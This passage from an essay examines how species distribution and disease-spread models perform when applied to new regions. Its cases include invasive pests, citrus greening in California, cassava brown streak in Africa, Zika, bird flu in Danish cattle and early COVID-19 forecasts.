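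The mammal data also lack variety. *Global Patterns of Niche Changes in Alien Mammals* used a tool that does detect new combinations, but novel climates covered more than 5% of the target region in only 19 of its 337 comparisons.

We should expect this similarity because a species has to survive in a region before anyone can map its invaded range there. A tropical beetle that arrives in Norway in a crate of fruit and dies in its first winter never enters the data. Nguyen and Leung also dropped every range with fewer than 20 records, which removes invasions that barely took hold.

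These tests therefore measure only how well a model predicts which parts of a region a species occupies, given that it has established there. An official in a pest-free country also needs to know whether the species can establish at all.

Leaving out failed introductions could bias estimates of a model's accuracy in either direction. Suppose a model rates Norway as suitable for the beetle, and the beetle arrives and dies out. Omitting this false alarm makes the model look more accurate than it is. If the model had rated Norway as unsuitable, the omission would instead exclude a correct prediction. To know which happens more often, ecologists would need records of failed introductions, which are rarely kept.

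Selection of this kind may also explain why models transferred better for generalists than for specialists in the 2022 study, even though species that live in a narrow range of conditions should be easier to model. Nguyen and Leung suggest a "censoring effect", in which most specialists fail abroad and never enter the sample. The few that succeed may be those that a competitor or other enemy had confined at home, and that spread abroad into conditions the native records never covered. They propose testing this with deliberate introductions, for which failures are often known.

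Forecasts for species that have not arrived have the same problem. *Forecasting alien species establishment and source regions*, a study of ants that might invade Japan, could not check its predictions for ants that had not arrived there. It therefore tested models for species that already live in Japan, identified which scores went with poor transfers, and used those criteria to filter the remaining forecasts. This is a sensible use of the available data, but the ants already in Japan are suited to it, so criteria that work for them may be too lenient for an ant from a very different climate.

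### Forecasts checked against later records

Another approach is to fit a model to what people knew early in an invasion and see whether it predicts the later records. This is possible for the Asian hornet because people have tracked it closely since it reached France from China in 2004. It spread across most of the country at 60 to 80 km a year.

Barbet-Massin, Rome and colleagues (2018), in *Can species distribution models really predict the expansion of invasive species?*, fitted models to European records from 2004 to 2010 and checked them against records from 2011 to 2015. They did not use AUC, because an empty site during an invasion may be suitable but not yet reached. Instead, they compared the suitability score of each new record more than 150 km from the first sighting with the scores of all other points at the same distance. If climate made no difference, 30% of the new records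 would fall in the top 30% of scores. More than 60% did, and fewer than 3% fell in the bottom 30%.

That is a good result, especially as the hornet was moving into new climates. The climates it occupied in the two periods overlapped by only 45%. At longer range (450 to 850 km), the result depended on which records the team used. With European records alone, 56% of the new records were in the top 30%. When the team added records from the native range in Asia, the figure was 31%, about what chance would give, although no new records fell in the bottom 30%.

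Every version of the model that Barbet-Massin and colleagues tested included European records. They did not test a model fitted only to Asian records, the only ones a French forecaster would have had in 2003. Their study is evidence that early records help predict where an invader will go next, but it has little bearing on a country the invader has not entered.

*Many unreported crop pests and pathogens are probably already present*, by Bebber, Field and colleagues, estimates the chance that each of 1,739 crop pests occurs in each of 384 countries, states and provinces. The model uses predictors such as the area of host crops, whether neighbouring regions have reported the pest, and how widespread it is globally, but no climate data. Its AUC was 0.88 on the international database used to fit it.

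The team then drew 100 random pairs of a pest and a Chinese province where the database had no record of that pest, and searched the Chinese-language literature, which the database had largely missed. The pest was present in 27 of the 100 pairs. They tested two versions of the model. The unweighted version counts every unreported pest as absent. The weighted version gives less weight to missing reports from countries that publish little science, and ignores missing reports from China. On the Chinese pairs, the AUC was 0.76 for the unweighted version and 0.75 for the weighted version.

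The drop from 0.88 is only a rough measure of the accuracy lost in transfer. The 100 pairs leave out every pest the database already listed for the province in question, and those would have included many of the easy cases. Chinese provinces were also part of the data used for fitting, so the test is closer to filling gaps in a map than to predicting a new region. With only 27 presences, the 95% intervals are also wide (0.66 to 0.86 and 0.64 to 0.86).

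### What a fall in AUC leaves out

AUC depends only on how a model ranks sites, so a fall from 0.82 to 0.70 carries no information about calibration. The Chinese test is useful here because Bebber and colleagues also published the curve that links the model's stated probabilities to what the literature search found. Putting numbers into that curve gives the following:

| Stated chance that the pest is present | Found present, unweighted version | Found present, weighted version |
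|---|---|---|
| 5% | 17% | 15% |
| 25% | 30% | 25% |
| 50% | 51% | 42% |
| 75% | 71% | 62% |

The two versions have almost the same AUC, but pests given a 75% chance of being present are actually present about 71% of the time in one version and 62% in the other. Both versions also seem to underestimate the chance of presence when they put it at 5%. These figures are rough, and the type of curve the team fitted cannot come close to zero at the low end unless it is very steep. Errors at the low end would still matter most, because 86% of all unreported pests worldwide received a probability below 25%.

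AUC can also fall when the map is correct. If a pest can live anywhere on a small island, a correct map would give every site the same high score, and the AUC would be 0.5. Something similar probably affects the transfer results. Of the numerical factors that Nguyen and Leung measured, the share of the available environment that the invader occupied in its new range had the largest effect, and models scored worst where that share was large. Islands usually have a narrow range of climates, which may partly explain why models scored so badly there.

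AUC also doesn't account for the harm done by different kinds of mistakes. Imagine a country of 1,000 districts, 100 of which a pest could invade. One map correctly ranks 40 of those 100 districts above all the others and orders the remaining 960 at random. A second map correctly ranks 360 safe districts at the bottom and orders the remaining 640 at random. Both have an AUC of exactly 0.70. With the first map, inspectors would find 40 vulnerable districts in their first 40 visits, but they would have to visit all 1,000 districts to be sure of finding every vulnerable one. With the second, they could be sure after 640 visits, but their first 40 would turn up only about six. A country with a small inspection budget should prefer the first map, and a country that a single missed outbreak would ruin should prefer the second.

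## What happened when crop-disease models were moved to new regions?

A suitability map gives no dates, so ecologists could only check whether a pest turned up in the places the map had ranked highly. A spread model also has to predict the pace of spread correctly. Researchers have applied two spread models, one for citrus greening and one for cassava brown streak, to new regions with at least some records to check them against.

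### Citrus greening: from Texas to California

Citrus greening reached Florida by 2005, and by 2018 the state's citrus production had fallen by 74%. A small insect, the Asian citrus psyllid, carries the bacteria that cause the disease from tree to tree. Nguyen and colleagues used the Lower Rio Grande Valley in Texas as their source region because surveyors there had started testing trees and insects before anyone found an infected tree. The Texan records therefore show the disease's spread from known starting points, unlike the Florida records.

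In the model, psyllids can bring the infection into a 1 km² cell from nearby infected cells, from across the Mexican border or from farther away, and people can bring it in on plants. The team fitted a rate for each route to surveys from December 2011 to August 2016. Psyllids from nearby cells had the highest rate, about a thousand times that of psyllids crossing the border and about ten thousand times that of infected plants that people moved.

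The same fit estimated that coordinated spraying by growers removed about 80% of the psyllids in commercial orchards (95% credible interval 75% to 83%) and that surveyors took 469 days on average to find an infectious cell (420 to 546). Both estimates depend on what growers and surveyors do. The simulated epidemic agreed well with Texan surveys from September 2016 to October 2018, which the team had not used in the fit.

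They then built a version for southern California, where the psyllid was already established:

| Part of the model | Where the Californian version got it |
|---|---|
| Transmission rate (0.33 a day) and distance scale (1.96 km) | Texas, unchanged |
| Time surveyors take to find an infectious cell | Texas, unchanged |
| 15 months from infection to infectiousness | Earlier studies of orchards and nurseries, unchanged |
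| Effect of temperature on psyllids | A published growth formula, applied to Californian weather |
| Map of citrus trees | California |
| Quarantines and removal of infected trees | Added, with random delays because the team lacked detailed records of the timing |
| Infected cells at the start | Inferred from Californian surveys up to June 2017 |

The new citrus map and the temperature formula account for covariate shift. Keeping the transmission rate unchanged assumes no relationship shift, meaning that a psyllid in California at 25 °C spreads the disease as readily as one in Texas.

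The team ran this version forward from June 2017 and compared the results with two years of Californian surveys. Simulated detections appeared in the right places and were about as clustered as the real ones, though perhaps too loosely clustered at short range. The number of detected cells matched at first, but then the simulated count kept accelerating while the surveyed count rose in nearly a straight line.

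The match on the map is weak evidence for the Texan transmission rate and distance scale, because two years is a short test for such a slow disease. In the model, a newly infected cell takes 15 months on average to become infectious, and surveyors take about another 15 months to find it. If infections had arrived evenly over the two years, surveyors would have found only about a fifth of them by June 2019. Most of the simulated detections probably came from cells that were already infected in June 2017, and the team had placed those infections using Californian data.

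The same delays make the overshoot hard to interpret. The transmission rate may be too high for California, but the model would also overshoot if surveyors there were slower than those in Texas, or if the team had inferred too many hidden infections at the start.

Nguyen and colleagues point to how few Californian psyllids carry the bacteria. By 2018, more than half of the psyllid samples tested in Texas carried them, compared with 0.25% in California since 2017 and about 2% in the Californian areas with the most infected trees. The Californian strains probably came from Asia rather than Florida. The local psyllids may pick up these strains less readily, which would be a relationship shift, though nobody knows why they would.

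I find this plausible, but the low figure may partly be a result of the slow epidemic rather than its cause. Psyllids pick up the bacteria from infected trees, and California removes infected trees when it finds them. In China, the share of infected psyllids was higher where more trees had the disease.

### What California found afterwards

The California Department of Food and Agriculture (CDFA) has continued to count infections of huanglongbing (HLB), also called citrus greening. The yearly figures below come from CDFA's *HLB Detection, Delimitation and Tree Removal* (2026). A "site" is a place with an infected tree or psyllid.

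| Year | Infected sites found | Plant samples tested | Sites per 1,000 samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 295 | 75,867 | 3.9 |
| 2018 | 422 | 87,812 | 4.8 |
| 2019 | 532 | 79,375 | 6.7 |
| 2020 | 362 | 70,606 | 5.1 |
| 2021 | 385 | 67,463 | 5.7 |
| 2022 | 884 | 71,878 | 12.3 |
| 2023 | 1,817 | 77,847 | 23.3 |
| 2024 | 1,226 | 78,588 | 15.6 |
| 2025 | 578 | 48,017 | 12.0 |

The acceleration that the model predicted came some years late. Between 2021 and 2023 the number of infected sites rose almost fivefold while the number of plant samples rose by only 15%, so extra testing cannot explain the increase. Anyone who had discarded the model in 2021 because detections had levelled off would have been surprised by the increase. However, a forecast that is wrong for several years and then looks better may have been right by accident, and the quiet years would have been costly for anyone who had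 budgeted for the faster epidemic.

I can't score this comparison. The model counts 1 km² cells, and one suburban cell can hold many infected gardens. Nguyen and colleagues' forecast for December 2021 is mainly a map of infection probabilities, which includes cells where nobody had yet found the disease.

The decline after 2023 is even harder to interpret. In 2025 the laboratories tested far fewer plants. Staff also stopped surveying around detection sites more than three miles from commercial citrus and checked only the sites themselves, according to CDFA's *CPDPC Op Subcommittee Meeting Minutes* (2025). This area included Anaheim, the city with the most infected sites. Neither change explains the drop in 2024, when testing was as heavy as in 2023.

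The simulations' geographic predictions have been more accurate. They indicated that surveyors would find more infected trees throughout Los Angeles and Orange counties, and that infections would become detectable in San Bernardino, Riverside and San Diego counties. By August 2026, Los Angeles and Orange had 84% of California's 6,707 infected sites, while San Bernardino had 440, Riverside 481 and San Diego 68. The success is modest because, although the simulations used no surveys after June 2017, several of these clusters were already public when the paper came out in 2023.

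Surveyors also search hardest near infections they already know about. CDFA's *HLB Testing Program 2025* (2025) reports that 2,063 of the 2,189 infected trees found in 2024 were found in surveys prompted by earlier finds. Counts collected this way will tend to agree with any forecast that starts from the known infections.

The share of psyllid samples testing positive rose from about 0.2% in 2021 to about 2% in 2024, which is closer to the Texan figure, though still far below it. But the number of samples fell from roughly 32,500 to 4,825, and if the later samples came from closer to infected trees, the share would have risen even if infection had not become more common.

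People may also move infected plants differently in the two states. Between 2021 and 2023, California officials destroyed 1,643 citrus and related plants at 27 home nurseries. CDFA's *CPDPC Operations Subcommittee Meeting Minutes* (2026) describe a commercial nursery that destroyed over 50,000 plants after illegally growing stock from budwood cut in the field. Nobody has published how many of these plants carried the disease, if any did. But the model's rate for infected plants comes from Texas, and there is no particular reason to expect illegal plant sales to be equally common in both states.

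### The psyllid in the Central Valley

Most of California's commercial citrus grows in the Central Valley, where the psyllid was still arriving. To forecast the disease there, Nguyen and colleagues first had to forecast the psyllid's spread, but they had too few trap records from the valley to estimate how fast it invades.

The team could not measure the invasion rate directly in Texas, because the psyllid already occupied the whole region when the surveys began in 2011. Infected psyllids had not yet spread everywhere, so the team measured how quickly they spread from cell to cell through the existing population. They assumed that healthy psyllids move in the same way and used the result (0.78 a day, interval 0.61 to 1.03) as the invasion rate. After adding Californian temperatures and the state's spraying programme, they compared the simulations with trap catches from 2015 and 2016, which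 they had not used to estimate the rate. The simulations matched both the growth and the clustering of the infested area well.

This is a better test of transfer than the one in southern California, because psyllids breed within weeks, so two years is a long time for them. However, it covers only a period when the state was treating every find, while the forecast to 2030 assumes that the state stops treatment once the psyllid occupies 30% of the valley's citrus cells.

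The state has continued its control efforts so far. In June 2026, staff found adult and young psyllids in a commercial grove in Tulare County. The grower treated the grove, and the last detection there was on 9 July. All 13 samples tested negative for the bacteria. A farm adviser quoted in Valley Ag Voice's *Infected Citrus Pest One Step Closer to Central Valley* said psyllid numbers in the valley were relatively low.

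As of August 2026, CDFA had listed no infected site in any Central Valley county. This is weak evidence against the disease forecast, because the forecast started by treating places with inconclusive samples as infected. If the trees there were healthy, the simulated epidemic began with infections that did not exist, and its rates could still be correct.

### Cassava brown streak: from Uganda to 32 countries

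The Texan model at least had Californian infections to start from. For most of the cassava belt there are no infections to start from, and even in the Congo nobody knows how far the disease has spread. Godding and colleagues dealt with this by simulating the whole epidemic from its beginning in Uganda and keeping only the simulations that agreed with what people had since reported. They did it as follows:

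1. They took parameter values from the Ugandan fit, started an epidemic in 2004 near Kampala and along the East African coast, and ran it for 50 years. They did this 10,000 times, and 9,072 runs finished.
2. Inside each finished run they imitated the Ugandan surveys of 2004 to 2017, at the same places and dates. They dropped the run if its share of infected fields was too far from the real one, either within 50 km of Kampala or in the country as a whole.
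3. Outside Uganda they had six reports of the disease: Rwanda, Burundi, Zambia, and the east, south-east and centre of the Democratic Republic of Congo. For all of these except central Congo, they required at least one infected field inside the reported area by the end of the year of the report. That left 991 runs.
4. They then applied the same rule to central Congo, which left 414 runs.
5. These runs already continued past 2050, so the forecast is simply a count. In 45% of the 414, the disease reaches Nigeria by 2050.

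The filtering changes which parameter values remain in the set, but not the values within any run. It also removes runs in which the disease was slow only by chance. Each run that passes provides a complete map of present-day infection, even for places where nobody has looked.

### Which checks used new data

The check made before any filtering is the most informative, because the transmission rate and kernel were estimated only from Ugandan surveys of 2004 to 2010, and the six reports from other countries had not been used to fit the model. The predicted arrival was close to the reported date for five of the six. The median simulated arrival was within a year of the reports from south-eastern Congo in 2016 and Zambia in 2017, each about 1,000 km from the first Ugandan cases. I think this is a good result for a model fitted to one country.

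The match between the model's median arrival year and the year of the report is also slightly too close. A disease arrives before anyone reports it, so an accurate model should usually predict arrival somewhat earlier than the report. Either surveyors noticed the disease almost at once or the model predicts arrival a little late.

The model's spread to central Congo was much too slow, with a median arrival about 10 years after the disease was reported there. Using only the 991 runs that matched the other five reports cut the gap to about 2 years. The central Congo report was not used to choose those runs, so this was a held-out test. It shows that reports from nearer countries carry information about a more distant one, although it rests on a single report. Only 414 of the 991 runs (42%) had reached central Congo by the time of the report, so arrival by that date was slightly less likely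 than not even in this subset.

After step 4, no reports were left to test against. The 45% figure for Nigeria comes from runs chosen because they fit every available record, so nobody can check it until the disease has spread further.

The earlier Ugandan test also used some of the data it was meant to predict. In 2023 Godding and colleagues started 65 simulations in 2011 and compared them with surveys up to 2017. All 65 passed, with a tolerance of 0.25 on the share of infected fields. But the surveys around Kampala showed a dip from 2013 to 2015, when projects were handing out virus-free cuttings. The team did not know the details of those projects, so they chose the proportion of fields replaced (15% in each of three rounds) to fit the dip. The national half of the test depended less directly on this choice.

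Filtering can also bias the forecast. Reports from outside Uganda can eliminate only runs that are too slow, because a lack of reports does not prove that the disease was absent. Only the Ugandan surveys can eliminate runs that are too fast. If a trader had carried infected cuttings to central Congo by lorry, the filter would favour runs with unusually long ordinary jumps, because only those get there in time, and the same long jumps would bring the disease to Nigeria too early. If the disease had instead been in central Congo for years before anyone reported it, the filter would have kept some runs that are too slow.

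### What no West African data could test

The forecast for Nigeria depends on several assumptions that the Ugandan surveys and the six reports do not test there:

- *All cassava is equally susceptible.* Every West African variety tested so far can catch the disease, but nobody has mapped which varieties grow where or measured how much they differ.
- *All whiteflies transmit equally well.* The whitefly is really a group of closely related species whose mix varies across Africa. Godding and colleagues knew of no published study comparing how well they carry these viruses.
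- *One kernel covers both insects and cuttings.* War and migration in Central Africa may have changed how people move cuttings.
- *Farmers keep planting the same amount of cassava in the same places.* Godding and colleagues expect planting to become denser, which would speed up the disease.

More resistant varieties or less effective whiteflies would delay the disease, while denser planting would bring it forward. Nobody knows whether these errors would roughly cancel.

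Godding and colleagues simulated direct introductions, which the overland forecast leaves out, by placing five infected fields near Lagos, Abidjan or Douala. In the simulations, at least half of West Africa's cassava fields had the disease within ten years, wherever it started. That is far faster than any spread seen in East Africa. The model produces this speed by multiplying the Ugandan transmission rate by West Africa's high cassava density and local whitefly numbers, but no outbreak has yet shown whether the disease really speeds up that much. I trust the warning about direct introductions more than the ten-year figure.

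### The runs that did not finish

The team left out 928 of the 10,000 cassava simulations because they hit a one-month limit on computing time. These runs probably weren't a random sample, because the simulation processes infections one at a time and so takes longer to compute larger epidemics. Epidemics become much larger once they reach Nigeria, so the time limit may have removed a disproportionate number of the runs in which Nigeria is infected.

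The paper's main text does not compare the 928 unfinished runs with the finished ones, but one can estimate their possible effect on the forecast. About 4.6% of the finished runs passed every filter, and at that rate about 42 of the unfinished runs would have passed too. The forecast would rise from 45% to 50% if all 42 reached Nigeria by 2050, and fall to 41% if none did.

For comparison, the 45% already has a margin of about 5 percentage points either way because it is based on only 414 runs. The unfinished runs would matter more if they passed the filters more often than the others. They may well have passed less often, since an epidemic that grows very fast in Uganda would fail the comparison with the Ugandan surveys. Repeating the 928 unfinished runs with a longer limit would show how often they pass. Until then, I'd treat the 45% as more likely too low than too high because of their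 omission.

### What the first months of a local outbreak can teach

Once a disease arrives, forecasters can start to replace borrowed parameter values with local ones. How soon they can do so depends on the parameter, as citrus canker in Miami shows. Wind-blown rain spreads this bacterial disease between trees. Inspectors mapped every citrus tree at four sites around the city, each with about 1,100 to 6,100 trees, and dated infections from October 1997 to October 1999 to within 30 days. Neri, Cook and colleagues (2014), in *Bayesian Analysis for Inference of an Emerging Epidemic*, used these records to examine what a forecaster could have known at each stage.

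The estimate of the distance scale was still imprecise after three months, but after six it was as precise as it ever became. At six months, only 69 of the 1,113 trees at the smallest site had the disease. The scale hardly changed for the rest of the epidemic, and at three of the four sites it was between 90 and 120 m.

The transmission rate jumped in months with major rainstorms and fell overall as the region entered a long drought. With three months of data, a forecast that assumed a constant rate was very uncertain but captured the general course of the epidemic. With six and then nine months of data, the forecast range narrowed, but the forecast overshot by more and more because the early months had been unusually good for the disease.

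When Neri and colleagues then supplied the model with the timing and size of the three future peaks in transmission, three months of data were enough for a good forecast of the next fifteen. A forecaster could not have had this information, because meteorologists cannot predict the path and strength of such thunderstorms more than about two hours ahead. The team also tried to calculate the transmission rate from temperature, wind and rain, and failed, partly because nobody knew how long the weather takes to affect the disease.

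Even a perfect estimate from one part of Miami would have been wrong in another. Transmission rose and fell similarly at the two sites in Dade County, a month apart, but the rate was about three times as high at one as at the other. The site with the higher rate also had a distance scale of only about 50 m. A rate measured in Texas or Uganda is therefore very unlikely to apply exactly in California or Nigeria.

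Six months is also an optimistic guide for cassava, because the Miami inspectors checked every tree, whereas surveyors in Nigeria visit only a sample of the country's cassava fields. In Miami, the estimate of the typical short jump settled early, but even two years of records were not enough to determine the kernel's shape at long range, because an infected tree far from the others might have caught the disease from inside or outside the site. Two kernels, one with far more long jumps than the other, were nearly identical over the first few hundred metres and fitted about equally well at three of the four sites. The early months of an outbreak may therefore reveal least about long jumps, which are what bring cassava brown streak to Nigeria in the simulations.

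## How have models of human and animal disease done in new countries?

Forecasters who apply a human disease model to a new country, like those who do this with a crop model, have to use estimates from elsewhere of how fast the infection spreads and how much harm it does. But people also change their behaviour as an outbreak approaches, sometimes because of the forecast itself, so conditions in the new country can change before anyone checks the prediction.

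### Zika: numbers from dengue, chikungunya and the Pacific

The mosquito *Aedes aegypti* is the main carrier of the Zika virus. Most infections cause mild symptoms or none, but an infection in pregnancy can leave the baby with microcephaly, an abnormally small head. After outbreaks on several Pacific islands, the virus turned up in Brazil in May 2015. By February 2016 the World Health Organization had declared an international emergency, but hardly anyone had measured how Zika spread in the Americas.

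In *Model-based projections of Zika virus infections in childbearing women in the Americas*, Perkins, Siraj and colleagues used data from other diseases to fill gaps in what was known about Zika. They divided Latin America and the Caribbean into 5 km squares and calculated the *basic reproduction number* in each, which is the average number of people one case infects when nobody is immune. They used local temperatures, mosquito maps and incomes, but took several of the biological values from dengue, which the same mosquito carries. They then calibrated the link between the reproduction number and the share of people infected, using surveys taken after 12 chikungunya epidemics and one Zika epidemic. Only two of those 13 surveys came from Latin America and the Caribbean.

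Four years later, Moore, Oidtman and colleagues (2020), in *Leveraging multiple data types to estimate the size of the Zika epidemic*, worked out how many people had probably caught the virus by the end of 2018:

| Infections, in millions | Projected in 2016 | Estimated afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Brazil | 37.4 (30.6–49.2) | 53.4 (40.8–64.9) |
| Mexico | 14.9 (12.8–17.5) | 25.6 (19.2–32.7) |
| Venezuela | 7.4 (6.6–8.2) | 6.6 (0.4–31.5) |
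| Latin America and the Caribbean | 93.4 (81.6–117.1) | 132.3 (111.3–170.2) |

The later total is 42% higher than the projection. That is closer than one might expect from a model built largely on other diseases, but it exceeds a figure that Perkins and colleagues had described as a plausible worst case because they assumed an epidemic in every square. For Mexico, the two ranges don't overlap.

The later estimate also comes from a model, because countries reported fewer than a million cases. Moore and colleagues, two of whom had worked on the 2016 projection, inferred the rest from how often different kinds of cases are reported. Their estimates were consistent with 15 of 18 local antibody surveys. But doctors often confused Zika with dengue and chikungunya, and *Co-circulation and misdiagnosis led to underestimation of the 2015–2017 Zika epidemic* found that the estimated size of the epidemic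 in countries such as Brazil depends on assumptions about which laboratory tests they used.

Perkins and colleagues also fitted an ordinary statistical model to the 13 surveys. It explained 89% of the variation between them, compared with 32% for the transmission-based model, so selecting by fit alone would have favoured it. Outside the surveyed places, however, it predicted that either nearly everyone or hardly anyone would catch Zika. It also predicted that where mosquitoes were common, rich populations would suffer more than poor ones.

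The risk to babies was harder to apply to new countries. Moore and colleagues cite an estimate from French Polynesia that 0.95% of infections in the first three months of pregnancy lead to microcephaly. The 2016 projection had 1.65 million infected mothers, about a quarter of them in those months, so this rate gives roughly 3,900 cases of microcephaly. By August 2017 countries had reported about 3,400 cases of birth defects linked to Zika, according to *After the epidemic* (Colón-González, Peres and colleagues, 2017).

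The closeness is partly luck, because the projection of infections was probably too low and many affected babies were never reported. Risk also differed greatly between states, which the total does not show. *Risk of microcephaly after Zika virus infection in Brazil, 2015 to 2016* put the risk of a notified case at 0.03% in Santa Catarina and 3.42% in Paraíba, assuming that half of pregnant women in each state caught the virus. Some of this difference must come from the assumption, because Moore and colleagues estimate that the share of people infected ranged from 1.6% to 77% across Brazilian states.

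### Which American counties were at risk?

Models for the United States differed even on where Zika could spread. *Consensus and conflict among ecological forecasts of Zika virus outbreaks* (Carlson, Dougherty and colleagues, 2018) compared four published models, each named below after its first author. Three were species distribution models. The fourth, Mordecai's, used laboratory measurements of how temperature affects transmission, and the table gives its narrowest and widest versions.

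| Model | Counties marked suitable, out of 3,108 | People living there, in millions |
|---|---|---|
| Carlson | 13 | 20 |
| Messina | 465 | 95 |
| Samy | 1,616 | 270 |
| Mordecai, narrowest | 1,937 | 218 |
| Mordecai, widest | 3,108 | 321 |

Five counties had local outbreaks, four in Florida and one in Texas, with 261 cases between them. The comparison, whose lead author also made the 13-county map, gives that map the best accuracy, 99.6%. That score means little, because a map with no suitable counties would have been wrong about only five and scored 99.8%. The published percentages imply that the 13-county map included only three of the five outbreak counties, while the 465-county map included all five.

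As with invading pests, a model isn't necessarily wrong when it rates a county suitable and no outbreak occurs there. Air conditioning, for instance, may have kept people and mosquitoes apart. Los Angeles County had no local outbreak, although nearly every version of the model rated it suitable and most versions simulated their largest epidemic there.

The choice of inputs mattered about as much as the choice of model. Samy's team had published four versions of their map, each using different predictors, and the number of counties marked ranged from 338 to 2,197. An official who saw only one version would not have seen this structural uncertainty.

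### Forecasts after the first cases

Estimates borrowed from another epidemic were more useful when the two epidemics were very similar. In *Improving early epidemiological assessment of emerging Aedes-transmitted epidemics using historical data*, Riou, Poletto and Boëlle (2018) looked back at Zika on Guadeloupe, Martinique and Saint-Martin. Chikungunya had spread through the same three islands two years earlier, with the same mosquito carrying it and the same doctors reporting cases. Both diseases had also reached six islands or archipelagos in French Polynesia.

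The team took each island's own transmission and reporting rates for chikungunya. They converted these into Zika rates using the ratio between the two diseases in French Polynesia, then updated them with the first weeks of Zika cases. They tested two alternatives, one using rates for a typical island of the region and one using no history:

| Forecasts made before the peak | No history | Typical island | Same island |
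|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted final size ÷ actual size | 3.3 | 1.7 | 1.1 |
| Upper limit for the worst week ÷ actual worst week | 15.3 | 7.5 | 2.4 |
| Average error in the date of the peak | 1.0 month late | 0.7 months late | 0.9 months late |

Data from the earlier epidemic also made the forecasts more stable. Without them, the predicted total for Martinique fell from 105,000 cases to 8,100 in a single week, whereas the final count was about 37,000. The earlier data did little to improve predictions of timing, however, and few places have had a nearly identical epidemic two years before.

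Early forecasts could also be far too low. Oidtman, Omodei and colleagues (2021), in *Trade-offs between individual and ensemble forecasts of an emerging infectious disease*, ran 16 models on Colombia's Zika records, adding the data in four-week steps. Before any case data were added, the models predicted very little Zika in most of the country. Adding twelve weeks of data eliminated nearly all the simulations with no epidemic and brought the forecasts much closer to the epidemic's actual course. Like the French tests, these were run after the epidemic, when the reports were complete.

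Most published Zika predictions came too late for that kind of updating to help. Kobres, Chretien and colleagues (2019), in *A systematic review and evaluation of Zika virus forecasting and prediction research*, reviewed 73 studies and found that 51% of the predictions appeared after the epidemic had peaked in the Americas. Only 43% of the studies gave the uncertainty for all their predictions, and 39% gave it for none. The review did not score accuracy, but it found that the models included almost no data on people's behaviour.

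### Bird flu: from American cows to Danish ones

Forecasters often assume, without saying so, that the target region resembles the source region. *Assessing the Spatial and Temporal Risk of HPAIV Transmission to Danish Cattle* (Chang, Gonzales and colleagues, 2025) includes that assumption in its equation as a number that anyone can change. The paper estimates how many Danish cattle might catch highly pathogenic bird flu from wild birds. Denmark had reported no such cases, so the researchers used two events in which the virus passed from birds to cattle in Nevada and Arizona.

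The chance that a given animal catches the virus in a given week is

*P* = 1 − exp(−(β × *p*) × *r* × *A* × Δ*t* / *N*)

β is the rate at which infected birds pass the virus to cattle in the United States, and *p* is the share of birds infected there during an outbreak. *A* is the abundance of waterfowl in a 9 km square, *N* is the number of cattle in it, and Δ*t* is one week. Multiplying *P* by *N* gives the expected number of infected cattle in the square. The data on American birds were not good enough to estimate β and *p* separately, so the team estimated their product.

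The scaling factor *r* represents all differences between the countries in how many birds carry the virus and how easily cattle catch it from them. In the main forecast, *r* is 1, which assumes no relationship shift. Maps of Danish cattle and waterfowl, and a European tool that estimates when the virus is present in wild birds, account for the covariate shift.

| Version of the model | Expected cattle infections in Denmark, 2024 | 95% interval |
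|---|---|---|
| *r* = 0.5 | 2.62 | 0.45–8.43 |
| *r* = 1 | 5.44 | 0.90–16.9 |
| *r* = 1.5 | 7.86 | 1.36–25.3 |
| *r* = 1, risk per animal not divided by *N* | 19.7 | 3.27–60.8 |

Because *P* is tiny, the result is almost proportional to *r*, so if Danish cows have a tenth of the American risk, 5.44 falls to about 0.54. The team chose the range of 0.5 to 1.5 for *r* without measurements to support it, and the range is narrow. If half as many Danish birds were infected and cattle were half as exposed to them, *r* would be 0.25, which is below the range. Danish dairy cows live mostly indoors, which should lower *r*, although large flocks of starlings get into the barns.

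Changing the form of the equation affected the forecast more than any tested value of *r*. In the main version, *N* almost cancels when *P* is multiplied by the number of cattle, so the expected infections in a square depend on its birds and hardly on its herd. The alternative doesn't divide by *N*, so infections rise with both birds and cattle. This multiplies the national total by 3.6 and shifts some of the risk from the coasts to inland dairy regions. An earlier version of the paper, which used three American events and handled bird infections differently, predicted 1.93 cases for the same year.

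Chang and colleagues point out that the riskiest weeks and places stay the same whatever the value of *r*. This happens because the model uses one *r* for the whole country and year, so this consistency is not independent evidence that the pattern is right. Danish cows that go outside do so in summer, while the predicted risk peaks in winter. If *r* were higher in the grazing season, the winter peak would be flatter or might even move.

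Denmark has still reported no infected cattle, but it has not actively looked for them. If the correct expected number of infections were 5.44, the chance of seeing none would be about 1 in 230 if inspectors caught every infection, but 58% if they caught one in ten. Testing milk in the areas that both forms of the equation identify as risky would provide more information about *r* than another year without reports.

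### COVID-19: what carried over from China

Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, forecasters could separate some of the differences that *r* combines. On 16 March 2020, Ferguson, Laydon and colleagues at Imperial College London published *Impact of non-pharmaceutical interventions (NPIs) to reduce COVID-19 mortality and healthcare demand*. They took the risk of death at each age from an analysis of Chinese data and a reproduction number of 2.4 from the early growth of the epidemic in Wuhan. They adjusted for Britain's age structure and for differences in how often each age group gets infected. The share of infected people expected to die rose from 0.66% in the Chinese analysis to 0.9% in Britain. They predicted that about 510,000 people in Great Britain would die if nobody changed their behaviour.

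The age pattern of COVID-19 deaths carried over well to new countries. Onder, Rezza and Brusaferro (2020), in *Case-Fatality Rate and Characteristics of Patients Dying in Relation to COVID-19 in Italy*, found that 7.2% of confirmed cases in Italy had died, compared with 2.3% in China, but that the rates were very similar within each age group up to 69. O'Driscoll and colleagues (2021), in *Age-specific mortality and immunity patterns of SARS-CoV-2*, later found that the age distribution of deaths below 65 was highly consistent across 45 countries. It varied more among older people, partly because some countries had far worse outbreaks in nursing homes.

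Forecasters who applied one country's death rate per confirmed COVID-19 case to another were also assuming that both countries detected cases in the same way, but testing policies differed. In late February 2020, Italy began to concentrate its tests on people with symptoms, which removed many mild cases from the count. The share of confirmed cases who had died then rose from 3.1% to 7.2% in about three weeks. The change in testing could raise this share even if the virus became no deadlier.

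The assumed reproduction number of 2.4 was also too low. Flaxman, Mishra and colleagues (2020), in *Estimating the effects of non-pharmaceutical interventions on COVID-19 in Europe*, put the starting value in 11 European countries at about 3.8. Different contact rates may explain part of the gap, but later analyses of Wuhan also gave values above 2.4, so some of the error was already in the source estimate. The gap mattered for policy because people have to cut their infectious contacts by 74% to shrink an epidemic with a reproduction number of 3.8, compared with 58% at 2.4.

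### When people respond to the forecast

The figure of 510,000 deaths assumed that Britain would change nothing, but the country locked down a week after the report came out. The lower death toll therefore doesn't show whether the model was right. Only parts of the prediction, such as the risk of death by age, could be checked.

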